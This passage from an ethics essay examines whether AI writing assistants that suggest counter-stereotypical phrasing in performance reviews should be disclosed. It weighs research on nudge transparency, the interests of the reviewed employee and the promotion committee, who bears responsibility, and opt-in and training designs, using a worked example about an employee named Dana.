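Disclosure seems to have weakened the defaults, but more than half of the effect remained, even though participants knew that other people had received the opposite default and so had little reason to read the ticked boxes as advice. This is a difficulty for Levy, because if defaults work only by recommending, a default that recommends nothing should have no effect. On the broader question of whether they cared more about comfort or about living longer, roughly four in five participants chose comfort whichever box was ticked. Defaults apparently had most influence where people's preferences were less settled, and many managers'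 opinions of an employee's analytical skill are probably unsettled too.

In *‘Fear of the Light’?*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2023) pooled 114 comparisons between open and hidden nudges from 19 publications, with nearly 21,000 participants. On average, disclosure made almost no difference (disclosed nudges were 0.04 standard deviations stronger). But the results varied widely, 103 of the comparisons concerned defaults, and only two studies took place in the field. This is decent evidence that a company can disclose a default on a form without weakening its effect, but much weaker evidence about phrases that appear while someone is writing.

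Secrecy can backfire. In the experiments in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, fewer people opted out of a default when they learned about it at the start. The results also suggest that people who were not told at the start may have felt deceived and found whoever endorsed the default less sincere. Staff who accidentally discover a hidden bias-correcting prompt could react similarly, and their employer would probably find it harder to introduce an open one later.

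Bruns and colleagues see their result as ethically encouraging because it suggests that nudges can be open and still work. But a nudge may work equally well after a warning either because people approved of its aim and went along with it, or because they disapproved and were unable to resist. De Marco and Douglas treat awareness of an influence and the ability to resist it as separate issues in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. A person can know about an influence without being able to resist it, and can sometimes resist one without knowing about it. In the experiments with political essays, warnings did not reduce the shift in opinion, although participants had no obvious reason to want an assistant to change their minds about the death penalty.

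Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people beforehand whether they share the assistant's aim. If a warning gives people real control, the effect should shrink among those who reject the aim and persist among those who accept it. If the effect persists equally in both groups, the warning has informed people without protecting them, and their continued use of the tool is poor evidence that they consent to its effects.

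Other designs might offer more protection than a notice. Hausman and Welch have little objection to cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favouring either outcome. An assistant could do something similar by holding back its suggestions until Dana's manager had finished a draft. The manager could then compare the suggestions with the original, and reject them without having to imagine what an unassisted draft would have said.

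### The person described and the reader

Even a manager who consents to an assistant can't consent on Dana's behalf. She will live with the review, and she usually won't know that software influenced it. Some of her interests also conflict. A real candidate might or might not accept the risk of being liked less, as Jennifer was, for a better chance of promotion, but nobody would have asked her.

An employer can't easily ask every employee how they want a manager's software to describe them, but it can make sure that the assistant adds only claims the record supports and applies the same standard to everyone. An assistant that offers different phrases depending on a candidate's sex doesn't apply the same standard, and could conflict with laws against treating applicants differently on that basis. Dana should also be able to read the review and correct it.

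Readers also have an interest in who chose the words. A promotion committee that reads "Dana is analytical" assumes that someone who has worked with Dana chose the word, and treats it as evidence. An assistant can weaken that evidence even if no one lies. Suppose managers writing alone use "analytical" for 60% of employees who are analytical and 15% of those who aren't. Seeing the word then multiplies the odds that an employee is analytical by four. If an assistant suggests the word so often that those figures rise to 80% and 40%, seeing it only doubles the odds. If the committee learns that the assistant suggests it mainly for women, it may start to discount praise of women in particular, including those who earned it.

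Reviews written without an assistant can mislead readers too. If managers regularly leave out women's technical work, the committee gets a distorted account, and a question from the assistant that brings out the missing facts makes the review better evidence. Readers expect the person who signs a letter to believe what it says, even if others helped with the wording, as colleagues and secretaries always have. A manager should therefore keep a suggested phrase only if they would say the same thing when the committee asked about it. A specific example, such as which fault Dana found and how, is more useful to the committee than a note saying that the manager used AI, because the committee can check the example.

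### Responsibility and skill

Liu and colleagues write that their approach keeps people "fully responsible for judgments", but later ask how to divide responsibility when biased outcomes occur despite the assistant. Dividing responsibility is more realistic. A manager who signs a false statement about Dana is responsible for it, because the manager could have checked. But the manager can't tell that the assistant offers "analytical" to women twice as often as to men across a thousand reviews. The developer and the employer can find that out, so they should answer for the pattern. If the developer hides the purpose of the suggestions, it also takes on more of the responsibility for individual sentences, because it has made them harder for the manager to judge.

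Someone also has to keep the standard up to date. Liu and colleagues note that stereotypes change, so a list of phrases that counters today's could look odd or patronising in ten years.

Long use of an assistant may affect how well managers write and judge without it. Bovens worries that people who are always being nudged become less able to run their own lives, which he calls infantilisation. He compares this to a teacher who raises her voice to get attention and then has to keep raising it. A nudge can work at first and still fail in the long term, though he admits that the long-term effect is hard to study. A manager who relies on an assistant to notice missing achievements may stop looking for them, and would then write worse reviews than before whenever the assistant was unavailable.

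The same manager might instead get into the habit of looking for women's technical work. By Bovens's test, a nudge has really changed someone's preferences only if the new behaviour fits with the rest of what the person wants and lasts after the nudge stops. He uses the fable of the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. If the fox goes back to eating grapes once somebody lowers the vine, his preference hadn't changed much. By the same test, a manager who mentions women's technical work only while the assistant is on writes better sentences but hasn't changed their outlook.

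Passing the test is not always good, though. Bovens notes that deeper and longer-lasting changes will worry some people more, because they come from habit and the wish for consistency, not from thinking the matter through. A manager who chose the assistant to break a habit wants a lasting change, but Martin never chose the hidden assistant and disagrees with it, so he has more to object to the better it works.

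### Training, opt-in and private use

Liu and colleagues suggest that the right balance between openness and effectiveness depends on the setting, and propose three ways of using their assistant.

In bias training, participants would practise with the suggestions, learn what they were for, and compare evaluations written with and without them to judge the influence for themselves. This is the easiest use to defend, provided the candidates are fictional, because no real person's salary depends on the exercise. If the trainer explains the purpose only afterwards, the exercise involves some temporary deception, and the results for advance directives suggest that an explanation may not fully undo its effect. Telling participants at the start would avoid this. The main doubt about training is whether a single session would change how anyone writes a month later.

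At work, managers would opt in after learning that the assistant may offer suggestions designed to counter common gender stereotypes. They could reject any suggestion or turn the suggestions off. Liu and colleagues compare this to Grammarly's tone and inclusivity features, whose users know that the tool will shape their writing but not exactly when. In Bovens' terms, the type of influence would be transparent, but individual instances might not be. Grammarly's features are more transparent than the proposed assistant, because a flag on "policeman" shows the writer which word is at issue. A small mark beside each counter-stereotypical phrase, with the reason one click away, would largely fix this.

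Opting in at work has to be voluntary in practice. If the personnel department can see who declined a tool for reducing gender bias, few people will decline. Bovens thinks people who choose to work for an openly paternalistic company have little to complain about, but that depends on whether the company was open about its paternalism before they joined. Schmidt (2017) argues in *The Power to Nudge* that a government's power to nudge need not let some people impose their will on others, if it is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Most employees don't elect their managers, so an employer would need a substitute for democratic control, such as letting staff representatives see and challenge the prompts.

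A voluntary scheme would also miss people like Martin, who has no reason to sign up. That is a serious limit if the aim is to protect the women on his team, but an open rule about evidence would reach him without being disguised.

The last proposal is for individuals who want to reduce their own biases. They would have full information and control, and perhaps a chart of how their wording had changed over time. Bovens sees little wrong with people nudging themselves, for example by not keeping alcohol in the house. The four-step argument for steering is strongest here, because the writer has confirmed its first step by installing the tool. The chart should belong to the writer, since an employer could use a record of someone's stereotyped wording against them.

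Private use still affects other people. A manager may volunteer to have their own habits changed, but the reviews they practise on are about real employees, and the promotion committee will read them as the manager's opinion. The duties to Dana and to the reader are the same whether the employer provided the assistant or the manager uses one on their own phone.

### Dana's review

Dana's manager has written that she was "lovely" with the client and "helped" get the system running. Suppose the employer has secretly set the office software to suggest phrases about competence when the text describes a woman, and the manager accepts "diagnosed the fault". Dana did find the fault herself, so the phrase is true. But the software would have suggested it even if a colleague had found the fault, and the manager can't see why it appeared. The employer has treated Dana fairly by luck, and has given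 the committee a sentence that looks like better evidence than it is. If the manager would have objected to the hidden setting, the employer has also used the manager for a purpose they didn't share.

Now suppose the manager turned on a check whose stated purpose is to flag reviews that praise someone's manner but leave out their work. Once the draft is finished, the check displays a question about the word "helped." The manager consults the incident log and writes, "Dana found the fault that caused the outage and kept the client calm while the team restored the system." The check influenced the manager, who would otherwise have left the sentence as it was. But the manager knew the question's purpose and could have ignored it. The log supports the new claim, and Dana still gets credit for how she treated the client.

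A manager who dislikes such checks could leave this one off but would still have an obligation to Dana to include the missing fact. The employer can openly require managers to include such facts, both for Dana and for the men on her team. If the log had shown that a colleague found the fault, "helped" would have been accurate, and the manager should have kept it.
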